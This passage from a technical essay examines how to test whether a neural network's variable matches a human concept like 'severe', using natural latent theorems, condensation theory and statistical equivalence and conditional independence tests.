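because U cannot remove more uncertainty about Y than there is. In the mouse recordings, where direct dependencies explained over 90% of the uncertainty about a neuron's output, no unrecorded variable inside the neuron could add more than a tenth of that uncertainty under the same conditions. The same limit applies to a human-level variable. If knowing "severe" left only 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether a child had a high fever, the residual dependence between fever and rash among severe cases could not exceed 0.02 bits, even if the tester knew nothing about its source.

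## What an approximate independence still guarantees about matching concepts

A candidate variable that leaves almost no dependence between fever and rash may not match "severe", because a copy of the fever reading would leave no dependence at all. Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents rule out such copies. When we compare the candidate with the concept, their theory uses the leftover dependence to limit how uncertain we can be about one once we know the other. This limit is tight enough to be useful for some concepts, but it can be too loose to guarantee anything for a category like "severe", which is made by dividing a continuous scale.

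### Mediation and redundancy

The theory starts from two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, which Wentworth and Lorell call observables. A variable M *mediates* between them, or screens them off from each other, if they are independent given M. The error is the residual dependence I(X₁; X₂ | M). A variable R is *redundant* if we can work it out from either observable alone, and its errors are the remaining uncertainties, H(R | X₁) and H(R | X₂). The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant over small patches of its frame, since any patch reveals it. But it is a poor mediator if the patches also share the same lighting. A natural latent both mediates and is redundant.

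The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable, up to the sum of their errors:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

Intuitively, M has to contain everything the two observables share, including R. In a test, R could be the human concept and M the candidate. The tester then needs to know how much the observables still depend on each other given the candidate, and how well each observable reveals the concept, but does not have to compare the candidate with human labels case by case.

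The result is in bits, which can be hard to interpret. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the theory, leaves open whether low remaining entropy means we can usually guess the variable correctly. For a yes-or-no concept it does, because the error rate of the best guess is at most half the remaining entropy in bits. A limit of 0.1 bits therefore means at most 5% of guesses are wrong. But the limit is only useful if it is well below the entropy of the concept itself. A condition that affects 1% of patients has only 0.08 bits of entropy, so a limit of 0.1 bits would be uninformative.

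### Adding up the errors

The proof builds a Bayes net one piece at a time and keeps a running total of its error. We begin with

X₁ ← M → X₂,

whose error is the mediation error. Next we attach a copy of R to X₁. The new graph implies that R depends on nothing except X₁, and this is wrong by at most H(R | X₁), because M and X₂ cannot remove more uncertainty about R than there is. Wentworth and Lorell call this rule the Dangly Bit Lemma. Attaching another copy of R to X₂ costs at most H(R | X₂), and gives

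R ← X₁ ← M → X₂ → R.

Ignoring X₁ and X₂ cannot increase the KL divergence, and it leaves the graph R ← M → R. If this graph held exactly, R would be independent of a copy of itself given M, which is possible only if M determines R. The graph's error is exactly H(R | M), so H(R | M) cannot exceed the running total.

The last step uses the Factorization Transfer rule. If the true distribution is within ε bits of *some* distribution that satisfies a graph, then its error on that graph is at most ε. This holds because the error measures how far the true distribution is from the product of its own conditional distributions, and no other distribution that satisfies the graph is closer.

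Two more rules are useful when a tester has evidence about several independencies. The Bookkeeping Rule is that adding arrows to a graph never increases its error. The Frankenstein Rule lets us combine graphs whose arrows are compatible with a single ordering of the variables. We can take the arrows into each variable from whichever graph we like, and the error of the result is at most the sum of the originals' errors, because a graph's error is a sum of terms, one for each variable. For example, suppose one graph leaves out only the arrow from age to fever, with an error of 0.01 bits, and another leaves out only the arrow from age to rash, with an error of 0.02 bits. A graph that leaves out both arrows has an error of at most 0.03 bits.

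### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is the more common face, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables, and they are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them with no error.

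The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. The exact calculation gives a remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median when only the second batch is known. As a check, 1,000 flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. This happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then up to one bit, which comes to roughly 0.06 bits on average.

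If we allow an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch's error is zero, so using each batch's own error halves this limit to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median given the exact bias is about 0.041 bits.

In this example, the mediator and the redundant variable differ, and neither is close to being a natural latent. We cannot recover the exact bias from any finite number of flips, and the median leaves the two batches strongly dependent because coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time have the same median.

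### What guaranteed translation requires

The theorem also identifies which variables one agent can be sure of finding in another agent's model. Suppose a person and a network make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If the person's variable is also redundant, the theorem applies with the network's variable as M, so the network's variable determines the person's, whichever mediator the network uses.

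The redundancy requirement is also necessary. The network could use a copy of X₁ as its mediator. A guarantee that covers every mediator must cover this one, so X₁ alone must determine the person's variable. The same argument applies to X₂. The trivial copies that spoil a test based on independence alone are therefore why redundancy is the right requirement to add.

If both variables are natural latents, each determines the other. In the approximate case there are two limits:

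- uncertainty about the concept given the candidate ≤ the candidate's mediation error + the concept's redundancy errors
- uncertainty about the candidate given the concept ≤ the concept's mediation error + the candidate's redundancy errors

A human concept leaves some residual dependence because it is coarse. This dependence enters the second limit as the concept's mediation error, but does not affect the first limit. We may therefore be able to read a coarse concept reliably off a network's variable, even if that variable contains a good deal more information.

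### Many observables

The guarantee gets weaker when we apply it directly to many observables. The mediation error is the sum of what each observable still reveals about the ones before it, so a thousand observables that each contribute 0.001 bits produce an error of about one bit. Redundancy is also harder to satisfy, because each observable alone has to determine the variable. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times. One roll reveals almost nothing about the bias, although any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate as all 1,000.

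They fix this by treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as the other. Grouping allows any dependence within each group, so by the Bookkeeping Rule it cannot increase the total mediation error. Grouping also makes the variable easier to recover from each observable.

The weather instruments from the start show how much this can help. Each instrument reports sunshine correctly with probability 0.9, so one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it is sunny. With two single instruments as the observables, the theorem guarantees only that a perfect mediator leaves no more than 0.94 bits of uncertainty about sunshine, out of one bit to begin with. With ten instruments in two groups of five, each group leaves 0.043 bits, and the limit falls to 0.09. A candidate that leaves no dependence between the groups would therefore be wrong about sunshine on fewer than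 one day in twenty.

### Coarsening the latent

Recording a variable less precisely also makes it easier to recover. In the coin example, we can divide the possible shares of heads into equal ranges and record only which range the first batch's share falls in. With two ranges, we record which side of the median it falls on.

| Number of ranges | Dependence between the batches given the range (bits) | Uncertainty about the range given the second batch (bits) | Sum |
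|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 0.06 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| 32 | 0.23 | 1.35 | 1.58 |

Fewer ranges make the record easier to recover but leave more dependence between the batches. The sum of the errors is smallest at about 16 ranges, where it is still 1.3 bits. When a coin's bias can take any value, there is no natural point at which to stop refining the description. If the coin had instead come from a box containing only coins that land heads 20% of the time and coins that land heads 80% of the time, the median would have almost no error of either sort.

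### Latents that nobody can pin down

The exact bias still seems like the right summary of the coin, and it comes closer to satisfying a weaker version of redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work required only that once we know one observable, the other adds little information about the latent. A variable that mediates and meets this condition is a *stochastic* natural latent. The version we have used so far, in which each observable must determine the latent, is called *deterministic*. For the coin's bias, the second batch adds half a bit to what we know from the first, because doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate by a factor of √2. The bias therefore has stochastic errors of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, although its deterministic errors are infinite.

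The weaker version, the stochastic natural latent, is easier to satisfy but guarantees less. If we attach the outcome of an unrelated dice roll to a stochastic natural latent, the combination is still a stochastic natural latent, but no other agent's variable could determine the roll. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's.

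In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof with a multiple of about 9. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it, hoping to improve the multiple, before they found an invalid step. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair the proof. The error does not affect the theorem about mediators and redundant variables, because that theorem uses the deterministic version throughout.

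A year later, Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, proved the result by a different route, with the help of language models and Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. For any two observables with finitely many values, some function Γ of the observables satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ K × [ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ],

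where Λ is any latent and K is the same number in every case. Lorell's proof gives K = 1,771. Commenters on Lorell's post soon lowered this to 698 and then 96, and showed that K cannot be smaller than 1.948. One of them also proved a version for any number of observables, with a multiple that depends on how many there are. In the coin example, the bias has a total stochastic error of 1.0 and the record with 16 ranges has a total deterministic error of 1.32, so the ratio is only 1.3.

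A deterministic latent may need much larger redundancy errors to leave no more dependence than the stochastic one. The stronger result that another commenter had hoped for, with no increase in dependence, is therefore false. Suppose two instruments give yes-or-no readings that agree 90% of the time, with both answers equally common. Let Λ be a copy of the first reading 1% of the time and blank otherwise. It reduces the dependence between the instruments from 0.531 to 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors total 0.005 bits. A constant function of the readings leaves the full 0.531 bits, and any other function has redundancy errors of at least 0.47 bits, about a hundred times as large as Λ's. But if we tolerate an extra 0.005 bits of dependence, the constant function is good enough. The counterexample works only if we allow no extra dependence, and nobody running a test has reason to be that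 strict.

The result is settled, but a tester can't yet do much with it. At K = 96, the stochastic errors would have to total no more than about 0.001 bits to guarantee deterministic errors of at most 0.1 bits. The theorem also shows only that some suitable function exists, and people may have no name for it, just as they have none for the sixteenths of the coin's range.

### Do the two sides have to agree about the world?

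The translation guarantee assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the two observables and divide them up in the same way. They don't have to agree about anything else. A network trained on millions of records will predict fever and rash differently from a doctor, but the error rules bound the effect of this disagreement. Suppose the doctor's distribution over the observables differs from the network's by a KL divergence of δ bits, and the network's variable mediates exactly in its own model. Then, by Factorization Transfer, the variable mediates to within δ bits in the doctor's model. For example, if the doctor puts the chance of a high fever at 30%, the network puts it at 20%, and they agree about the rash given the fever, then δ is 0.04 bits.

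Someone with a set of patient records can avoid the assumption by calculating both the human label and the candidate variable for the same patients. The theorem then applies directly, because there is only one distribution. The conclusion holds only for patients like those in the records.

The need to agree on how to divide the world into observables is harder to avoid. A variable that is redundant over two groups of weather instruments may not be redundant over a morning and an afternoon. The tester should therefore choose the observables before looking at the candidate, for the same reason that the line between mild and severe should be set beforehand.

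### Concepts that have no natural latent

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observables are independent given that shared value. If every combination of readings is possible, as with the imperfect weather instruments, only a constant is exactly redundant. Conditioning on a constant leaves the instruments as dependent as before, so they have no exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell accept that interesting cases are usually approximate and that even an approximate natural latent may not exist. They suggest that people who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those. This is sensible advice for coining words, but a tester has to work with words people already use.

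The category "severe" shows how badly this can go. In the earlier example, severity follows a normal distribution, "severe" means the upper half, and each sign equals the exact severity plus independent noise of the same variance. One sign leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the case is severe, out of a possible 1 bit. Grouping several signs reduces that uncertainty, but it also makes the category a worse mediator, because each group reveals more about the exact severity, which the category doesn't record. Suppose the network has a variable that divides the cases at exactly the same point as the doctor. The last column shows the theorem's limit on our uncertainty about this variable once we know the doctor's label.

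| Signs in each group | Uncertainty about "severe" given one group (bits) | Dependence between the groups given "severe" (bits) | Limit from the theorem (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.97 | 2.17 |

The true uncertainty is zero, since the variables are identical, but the theorem's limit is above 1 bit however many signs we use. The theorem therefore cannot certify even a perfect match with a category like this. It gives a tighter limit in the other direction. A candidate that tracks the exact severity leaves no dependence between the groups, so with a hundred signs in each group, it must determine "severe" to within about 0.21 bits. The same limit applies to a candidate that tracks the exact severity along with much else.

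"Severe" differs from "sunny" in the ten-instrument example because the instruments responded only to whether it was sunny, not to how bright it was. The theory is much better suited to concepts that mark distinct kinds with little in between, such as species, than to categories that divide a continuum, such as many medical and social ones.

People also care about things that ordinary measurements barely reveal, such as whether a patient is hiding pain. If neither observable determines the concept, the redundancy errors are large whatever the network has learned.

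### Information that lies only in combinations

Requiring redundancy excludes some clear concepts. For example, whether two fair coins match is one bit of information, but neither coin alone gives any information about it, so the redundancy error is the full bit. Information that is present in a combination but absent from its parts is called *synergistic*.

One reply is to choose different observables, such as attempts to open the door. We can learn whether the key fits the lock from either of two attempts, so the concept is redundant over attempts. This works for any combination that affects several later events. It fails if the combination occurs once and leaves few traces, or if the network sees only the separate parts. A tester who finds a large redundancy error should therefore check whether the parts together reveal the concept before concluding that the observables carry no information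 about it.

### Condensation

Natural latents also treat a concept as a single variable shared by all the observables. Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) allows many variables, each shared by a different set of observables. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag, and the less text the clerk has to fetch in total, the better. Information relevant to two questions should go in one notebook tagged with both, since otherwise the clerk has to fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both.

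*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example in which a fair coin picks the topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then one of two equally likely words on that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries one bit of information, and so does each choice of word. We can compare three ways to organize this information.

| Words asked about | Minimum cost (bits) | Each word stored whole | Topic stored once, tagged with all three words | Topic tagged only with words 2 and 3 |
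|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A filing system is a *perfect condensation* if answering any set of questions requires retrieving only the minimum amount of information. In this example, a perfect condensation stores the topic separately. The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. In *Condensation and Relevance*, Demski (2026) likewise finds that condensing repeated flips of one coin picks out the coin's bias as the shared variable.

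Work published in 2026 connects the two theories in both directions. Given a natural latent Λ, we can put it in a notebook tagged with every observable and store what remains of each observable separately. For any set A of observables, the cost is then

H(Λ) + sum over i in A of H(Xᵢ | Λ) ≤ H(X_A) + mediation error + redundancy error,

so the filing system overspends by at most the sum of the two errors. In the other direction, if we start with a good condensation and gather every notebook shared by at least two observables, the result mediates between the observables, and we can recover it from all of them but one. This is the weaker kind of redundancy that the thousand rolls of the die satisfied. To recover it from each observable alone, nearly all the shared information has to be in the notebook tagged with everything.

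Eisenstat proves that in any two perfect condensations of the same observables, the notebooks whose tags include a given set jointly contain the same information. When the condensations are only approximately perfect, some information may end up in neighbouring notebooks. This guarantee covers hierarchies of concepts, which a single natural latent cannot represent, but it matches a concept only together with the broader concepts above it. A tester could confirm that "measles severity" and "general state of health" jointly have counterparts in the network without confirming that the network separates them.

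The match can also fail to be one to one. For a random walk of 1,000 steps, one description might start with the position at step 500 and then fill in each half, while another starts with the position at step 530. Both divide the walk into independent parts equally well, but neither position determines the other. Several variables from one description are needed to approximately determine a variable from the other. Eisenstat's later research agenda treats such cases as open problems, along with scenes in which large and small features overlap in scale.

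Synergistic information is also a problem for condensation. Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately, and the two coins and the note on whether they match are a simple example. Each of the three carries one bit and any two are independent, so an ideal system would store nothing in common between any pair. Fetching all three would then take three bits, when two are enough to reconstruct everything. Demski also objects that the theory doesn't account for the computation required, and that the rule that clerks fetch every notebook with a matching tag is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible.

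Kirchner appears to have been the first to try calculating condensation costs for real language models, including GPT-2 small. Kirchner compared features from sparse autoencoders with those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. On artificial data with seven yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder achieved 86% of the possible saving. It also did better than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier in the text, because the autoencoder used separate features for individual words. Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's agreement theorem, but proposes doing so by training two autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts shared by the same words.

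## Setting a tolerance and testing against it

The doctor's own category of "severe" leaves some dependence between fever and rash, so we can't fail a candidate variable merely for leaving some too. We need a limit on how much dependence is acceptable, and a way to tell from a finite number of records whether the candidate stays within it. Standard tests of conditional independence don't provide this, because their *null hypothesis*, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it, is that the dependence is exactly zero. Coarse variables usually leave some dependence, so with enough data these tests will reject almost any independence that people believe in.

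### How many records it takes to reject

The *power* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false. To detect a correlation ρ between two normal variables with 80% power, a test at the 5% level needs about

n = 3 + ( (1.96 + 0.84) / artanh ρ )² cases.

The estimate of artanh ρ, Fisher's transformation of the correlation, is roughly normal with standard error 1/√(n − 3). The test rejects when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and it has 80% power when the true value is a further 0.84 standard errors away. The formula also works for partial correlations. According to *Multiple Testing and Error Control in Gaussian Graphical Model Selection*, these behave like ordinary correlations with the sample size reduced by the number of variables we condition on.

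We divided a normally distributed severity into equally common categories. Two categories left a correlation of 0.27, which takes about 110 cases to detect. Five left 0.09, which takes about 900, and ten left 0.04, which takes only about 5,100. The number of cases needed is roughly 5.7 divided by the residual dependence in bits, so detecting 0.013 bits would take about 440 cases.

Whether a five-grade label passes the test therefore depends mainly on how many records the hospital kept. The same label passes about 85% of the time with 100 records and almost never with 5,000.

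A pass is also weak evidence. *Bayes factor functions for testing partial correlation coefficients* (2025) points out that p-values do not directly measure support for the null hypothesis, and it proposes Bayesian tests that do. These tests can favour zero correlation over non-zero correlation, but exactly zero is still the wrong hypothesis for a coarse concept. The statistician John Tukey thought it foolish to ask whether two effects differ, since they always differ in some decimal place. Dette and Kroll (2024) quote him in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations* and apply the same reasoning to dependence.

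### Making dependence the null hypothesis

Unlike a standard independence test, an *equivalence test* takes as its null hypothesis that the dependence is at least as large as a chosen tolerance. The tester concludes that the dependence is smaller only if the test rejects that hypothesis. For a correlation, the simplest procedure is to calculate a 90% confidence interval and check that it lies entirely between minus and plus the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end is used for a separate one-sided test at the 5% level.

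Suppose 1,000 records show a correlation of 0.09 between fever and rash given the candidate, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.14. An ordinary test rejects exact independence, with a p-value of about 0.004. Using an equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.15, the tester can also conclude that the correlation is small enough. These results are compatible because there is some dependence, but it is within the tolerance. If the interval had run from 0.10 to 0.20, the tester would have had to report an inconclusive result.

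*A cautious approach to constraint-based causal model selection* (Malinsky, 2024) proposes this reversal for algorithms that learn causal graphs from data. The usual algorithms start with every variable connected and remove an arrow whenever a test fails to reject independence. Malinsky objects that this means repeatedly accepting the null hypothesis, often with little power, and tends to produce graphs with too few arrows. The proposed algorithm removes an arrow only if the data show that the association is tolerably small. Malinsky's threshold depends on the sample size, but a tolerance that allows for a coarse concept should stay fixed, because the concept does not get finer as records accumulate.

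Other tests use a tolerance without reversing the burden of proof. Dette and Kroll's null hypothesis is that the dependence does not exceed the threshold, which suits a researcher looking for dependencies large enough to matter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) describes what it calls an equivalence test for circuits, parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. Its null hypothesis is likewise that a difference lies within a tolerance chosen by the user. If there are too few data to give the test much power, a poor circuit can pass. Certifying a candidate variable should require more data than that.

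An equivalence test needs many cases when the true dependence is close to the tolerance. The table lists the approximate number needed for 80% power at the 5% level.

| Tolerance (correlation) | Cases needed if the true correlation is zero | Cases needed if it is 0.093, as with five grades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 850 | 140,000 |
| 0.12 | 590 | 8,600 |
| 0.15 | 380 | 1,900 |
| 0.20 | 210 | 520 |

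A tester who sets the tolerance just above the expected residual will therefore seldom reach a verdict.

*New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables* (Ostrovski, 2026) covers variables with a few categories. It compares the proportion of cases in each cell of a table with the proportion that independence would predict. One of its measures is the typical relative difference between the two. Suppose all cells of a three-by-three table are equally common, so the variables are independent. With 90% power, the better version of the test can then establish independence to within a tolerance of 0.40 with 100 cases, 0.126 with 1,000 and 0.040 with 10,000. These tolerances correspond to about 0.12, 0.011 and 0.001 bits of mutual information. To test for independence within a category such as "severe", we would need that many cases in the category.

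Ostrovski also found that the tests declare independence too readily when some categories are rare. In simulations with a nominal error rate of 5%, the actual rate reached 13% in the worst case. Rare categories are common in medicine, so this is a limitation for the paediatrician's records.

If people can't agree on a tolerance in advance, the tester can report the smallest one the data would support, which is about 0.14 in the example with 1,000 records. Readers can then compare that figure with their own limit, but the tester should not choose a tolerance of 0.15 after seeing it.

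### Where the tolerance comes from

One way to set the tolerance is to use a finer set of labels. Suppose doctors regrade a sample of records on a ten-point scale, or order a blood test that measures severity more precisely. If the correlation between fever and rash falls from 0.27 given the original two categories to 0.04 given the ten grades, nearly all of the residual comes from coarseness, and a tolerance for the two-category concept has to be somewhat above 0.27. If it falls only to 0.20, that suggests a missing common cause such as age, and it is better to condition on that cause as well than to widen the tolerance.

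Disagreement between labellers gives a second estimate. In the weather example, suppose two people each label days as sunny or not, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the other and of the instruments. They will disagree on 9.5% of days. A tester who observes this rate can work backwards to the 5% error rate and then calculate how much dependence between the instruments remains given one person's labels. Among days labelled "sunny", 5% are not, and on those days both instruments tend to report no sun. The remaining dependence between two instruments is 0.037 bits.

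A tolerance of 0.037 bits is nearly three times the 0.013 bits left by a copy of the evaluator's majority vote, so the copy would pass. A candidate that passes has done about as well as a second labeller, which may be all the tester wants to know. The calculation also fails if labellers make the same mistakes. Two doctors who trained together may agree on nearly every case even when both are wrong, and their low rate of disagreement would make the tolerance too strict.

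The tolerance can also come from how people will use the result. *Testing for practically significant dependencies in high dimensions* (2022) suggests studying how accurate later calculations that assume independence remain when it is only approximate. Suppose a clinic plans its beds by multiplying the probabilities of a high fever and an extensive rash among severe cases. If each sign occurs in half of these cases, the clinic expects 25% to have both. With a correlation of ρ, the true figure is 25% + ρ/4, so a clinic that can accept an error of three percentage points can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.12. When the decision depends on inferring the concept from the candidate, the natural latent bound gives a tolerance directly in bits, because the residual dependence is one of its terms.

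These methods can conflict. If the category "severe" itself leaves a correlation of 0.27 and the clinic can tolerate only 0.12, no variable that matches the category will be good enough for planning beds. The clinic needs a finer concept, and a variable's failure to meet the 0.12 limit is not evidence against the network.

Many researchers instead borrow a convention for classifying correlations as "small", "medium" or "large". Dette and Kroll note that the definitions differ between disciplines and between measures of dependence.

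### Local independence in psychological tests

A psychological test or questionnaire consists of many items that are supposed to measure one underlying trait, such as mathematical ability. The items should be correlated only because of that trait. Psychometricians call this *local independence*, and it is the same requirement as screening off. In the Rasch model, one of the most widely used, the probability that a person with ability θ answers an item of difficulty β correctly is

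exp(θ − β) / (1 + exp(θ − β)),

independently for each item once we know θ.

*Critical Values for Yen's Q3* (Christensen, Makransky and Horton, 2017) describes how conditional independence can fail in questionnaires. Someone who can walk several miles can also walk one, so answers to questions about the two distances remain dependent however precisely we know a patient's mobility. Two questions may also be rewordings of each other, or a group of questions may measure a second trait. Ignoring the dependence makes the questionnaire look more reliable than it is, because nearly identical questions count as separate evidence.

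The usual check is the Q3 statistic, which Wendy Yen proposed in 1984. For each person and item, the researcher subtracts the score that the model predicts from the actual score. Q3 is the correlation between these differences for a pair of items, taken across people. Researchers compare the largest Q3 with a cut-off. The most common cut-off is 0.2, but Christensen and colleagues found published studies that used 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For normal variables, correlations of 0.1 and 0.7 correspond to 0.007 and 0.49 bits of mutual information, so the loosest cut-off allows nearly seventy times as much dependence as the strictest.

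Christensen and colleagues criticise the cut-offs because they have little evidence behind them and ignore the size and structure of the data. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each of 204 combinations of conditions, with local independence holding exactly in every case. The largest Q3 that arose by chance fell with the number of people and rose with the number of items. A single cut-off will therefore be too strict for some questionnaires and too lenient for others.

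Q3 is also biased downwards, because researchers estimate a person's ability from the same answers whose dependence they are checking. A lucky answer on one item raises the estimated ability, so the person seems to underperform on the others. *Examining Clinical Opinion and Experience Regarding Utilization of Plain Radiography* quotes Yen's approximation that the expected value under local independence is −1/(n − 1) for n items, or −0.11 for ten. The same problem can arise when a neural network computes severity from fever and rash, because conditioning on the computed severity can push the correlation between the two symptoms below zero.

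A common correction, subtracting the average Q3 over all pairs from the largest Q3, can change the conclusion. *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of a Moroccan Arabic version*, a study of a ten-item checklist for nicotine dependence, reports a largest Q3 of 0.196 and concludes that local independence holds because this is below 0.20. If the average was near the −0.11 expected for ten items, the corrected value would be about 0.31, which would exceed the 0.30 cut-off that *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument*, a study of a questionnaire for women with breast cancer, uses for corrected values.

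The breast cancer study had a much larger violation. Its highest corrected value was 0.703, for questions about numbness at rest and during activity. The researchers reviewed the content of the flagged pairs and judged them clinically related but conceptually distinct. Two questions can differ in meaning and still be strongly dependent, so this judgment may be a good reason to keep both questions, but it doesn't remove the violation. A tolerance does little to constrain researchers if they can waive it after seeing which pairs exceed it.

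Christensen and colleagues recommend simulating data from the fitted Rasch model for each questionnaire and taking the cut-off from the simulated values of Q3. This accounts for chance variation, but the simulations assume exact local independence, so the cut-off shrinks as the sample grows, and a large enough study will again flag dependencies too small to matter. A tester can adapt the method by simulating data whose dependence equals the tolerance, then checking whether the observed dependence is clearly lower than in the simulations.

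### Conditioning on a continuous variable

If the conditioning variable is a category such as "severe" or "mild", we can use shuffling as a valid test of exact conditional independence. We shuffle the rash values among the severe cases and separately among the mild ones, which removes any dependence within each category, and compare the real data with many shuffled versions. But a network's activations are usually continuous, so no two patients have exactly the same value of the candidate variable and there are no groups to shuffle within.

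Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this difficulty is fundamental. If a test's false positive rate is at most 5% for every distribution in which A and B are independent given a continuous C, then the test also rejects at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent. Such a test is therefore no better at detecting dependence than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. This result is much stronger than the claim that no test can detect every kind of dependence.

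He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, use an example to show why conditional independence is hard to test. Let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus independent noise with variance 1. The correlation between A and B is 0.89, and C appears unrelated to either. Yet A and B are exactly independent given C, because C contains the digit. Whenever two variables appear dependent given C, the data can't rule out that some fine detail of C accounts for the dependence.

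Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. Suppose fever and rash are positively correlated when the thirtieth digit of the candidate is even and negatively correlated when it is odd. The residual dependence can be large, but fever and rash will look independent in any realistic sample. A test that allowed for every such pattern could never establish that the dependence is below a tolerance.

The solution is to assume that patients with nearly equal values of C have nearly the same distributions of fever and rash. Statisticians call this assumption *smoothness*. It is plausible for severity, and usually for a network variable, but the data alone cannot confirm it.

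Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on a mild version of this assumption. We fit one regression that predicts A from C and another that predicts B from C, then check whether the prediction errors are correlated. The test is valid for large samples if the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Neither regression has to be very accurate, and a good one can compensate for a poor one.

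Poor regressions create false dependence in the same way as coarse categories. Whatever part of C's influence both regressions miss remains in both sets of errors, where it looks like a direct connection. In simulations by He and colleagues, a related test falsely rejected independence 21% of the time in one simulation and 10% in another, when the target was 5%. Collecting more test cases without improving the regressions makes false rejections more likely, because the test becomes more sensitive to the dependence the regressions created.

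The covariance of the errors can also miss real dependence. He and colleagues simulated a correlation that rises and falls like a sine wave as C increases and averages zero, so a test of the average covariance cannot detect it. This is the more dangerous failure for an equivalence test, so the tester should also check the correlation within separate ranges of the candidate.

### Bins that create dependence

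A tester can also sort the cases by C, divide them into bins and shuffle A within each bin. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) describes this method with bins fixed in advance. But the bins are the tester's own coarse categories, and they may not screen off A from B even if C does so exactly. In the earlier example, ten equally common bins leave a correlation of 0.04 between fever and rash. With 5,000 cases, a test that uses these bins will reject conditional independence about 80% of the time, although the signs are independent given the exact severity.

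Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, a later article with the same main title, prove limits on this error and let the tester choose the bins after seeing the values of C. Suppose that when C changes by a distance d, the probability of any event concerning A alone or B alone changes by at most L × d. If no bin is wider than h, the false positive rate exceeds its target by at most

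4nL²h².

With 1,000 cases and L = 1, this limit is 0.4 for bins of width 1/100, which is too large to be useful, and 0.016 for bins of width 1/500. The square comes from multiplying A's variation within a bin by B's. If either distribution is constant within bins, the extra error is zero, just as the covariance within a category was zero unless both means varied.

The number of bins therefore has to grow with the sample size, n. Chen and colleagues show that growth faster than the square root of n is enough, or faster than n to the power 2/5 if the test statistic is a well-behaved sum over bins. A test with a fixed set of ten bins becomes less valid as the sample grows.

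At the other extreme, each bin can contain only two cases. We sort 1,000 patients by the candidate's value, pair neighbours, and count the pairs in which the patient with the higher fever also has the worse rash. If the candidate screens off the signs from each other, we expect to count about 250 of the 500 pairs, give or take 11. If it records only which half of the severity scale a patient is in, the remaining correlation of 0.27 raises the expected count to about 290. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the distributions are smooth, a test using pairs loses only a limited amount of power compared with the best possible test.

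Sometimes the data are already binned, as when a hospital records only grades of severity. *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (2024) warns that ordinary tests on such data can miss independence among the underlying continuous variables. It instead estimates the relations among those variables from the recorded categories. *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) improves on earlier methods that lost information by reducing every variable to two values.

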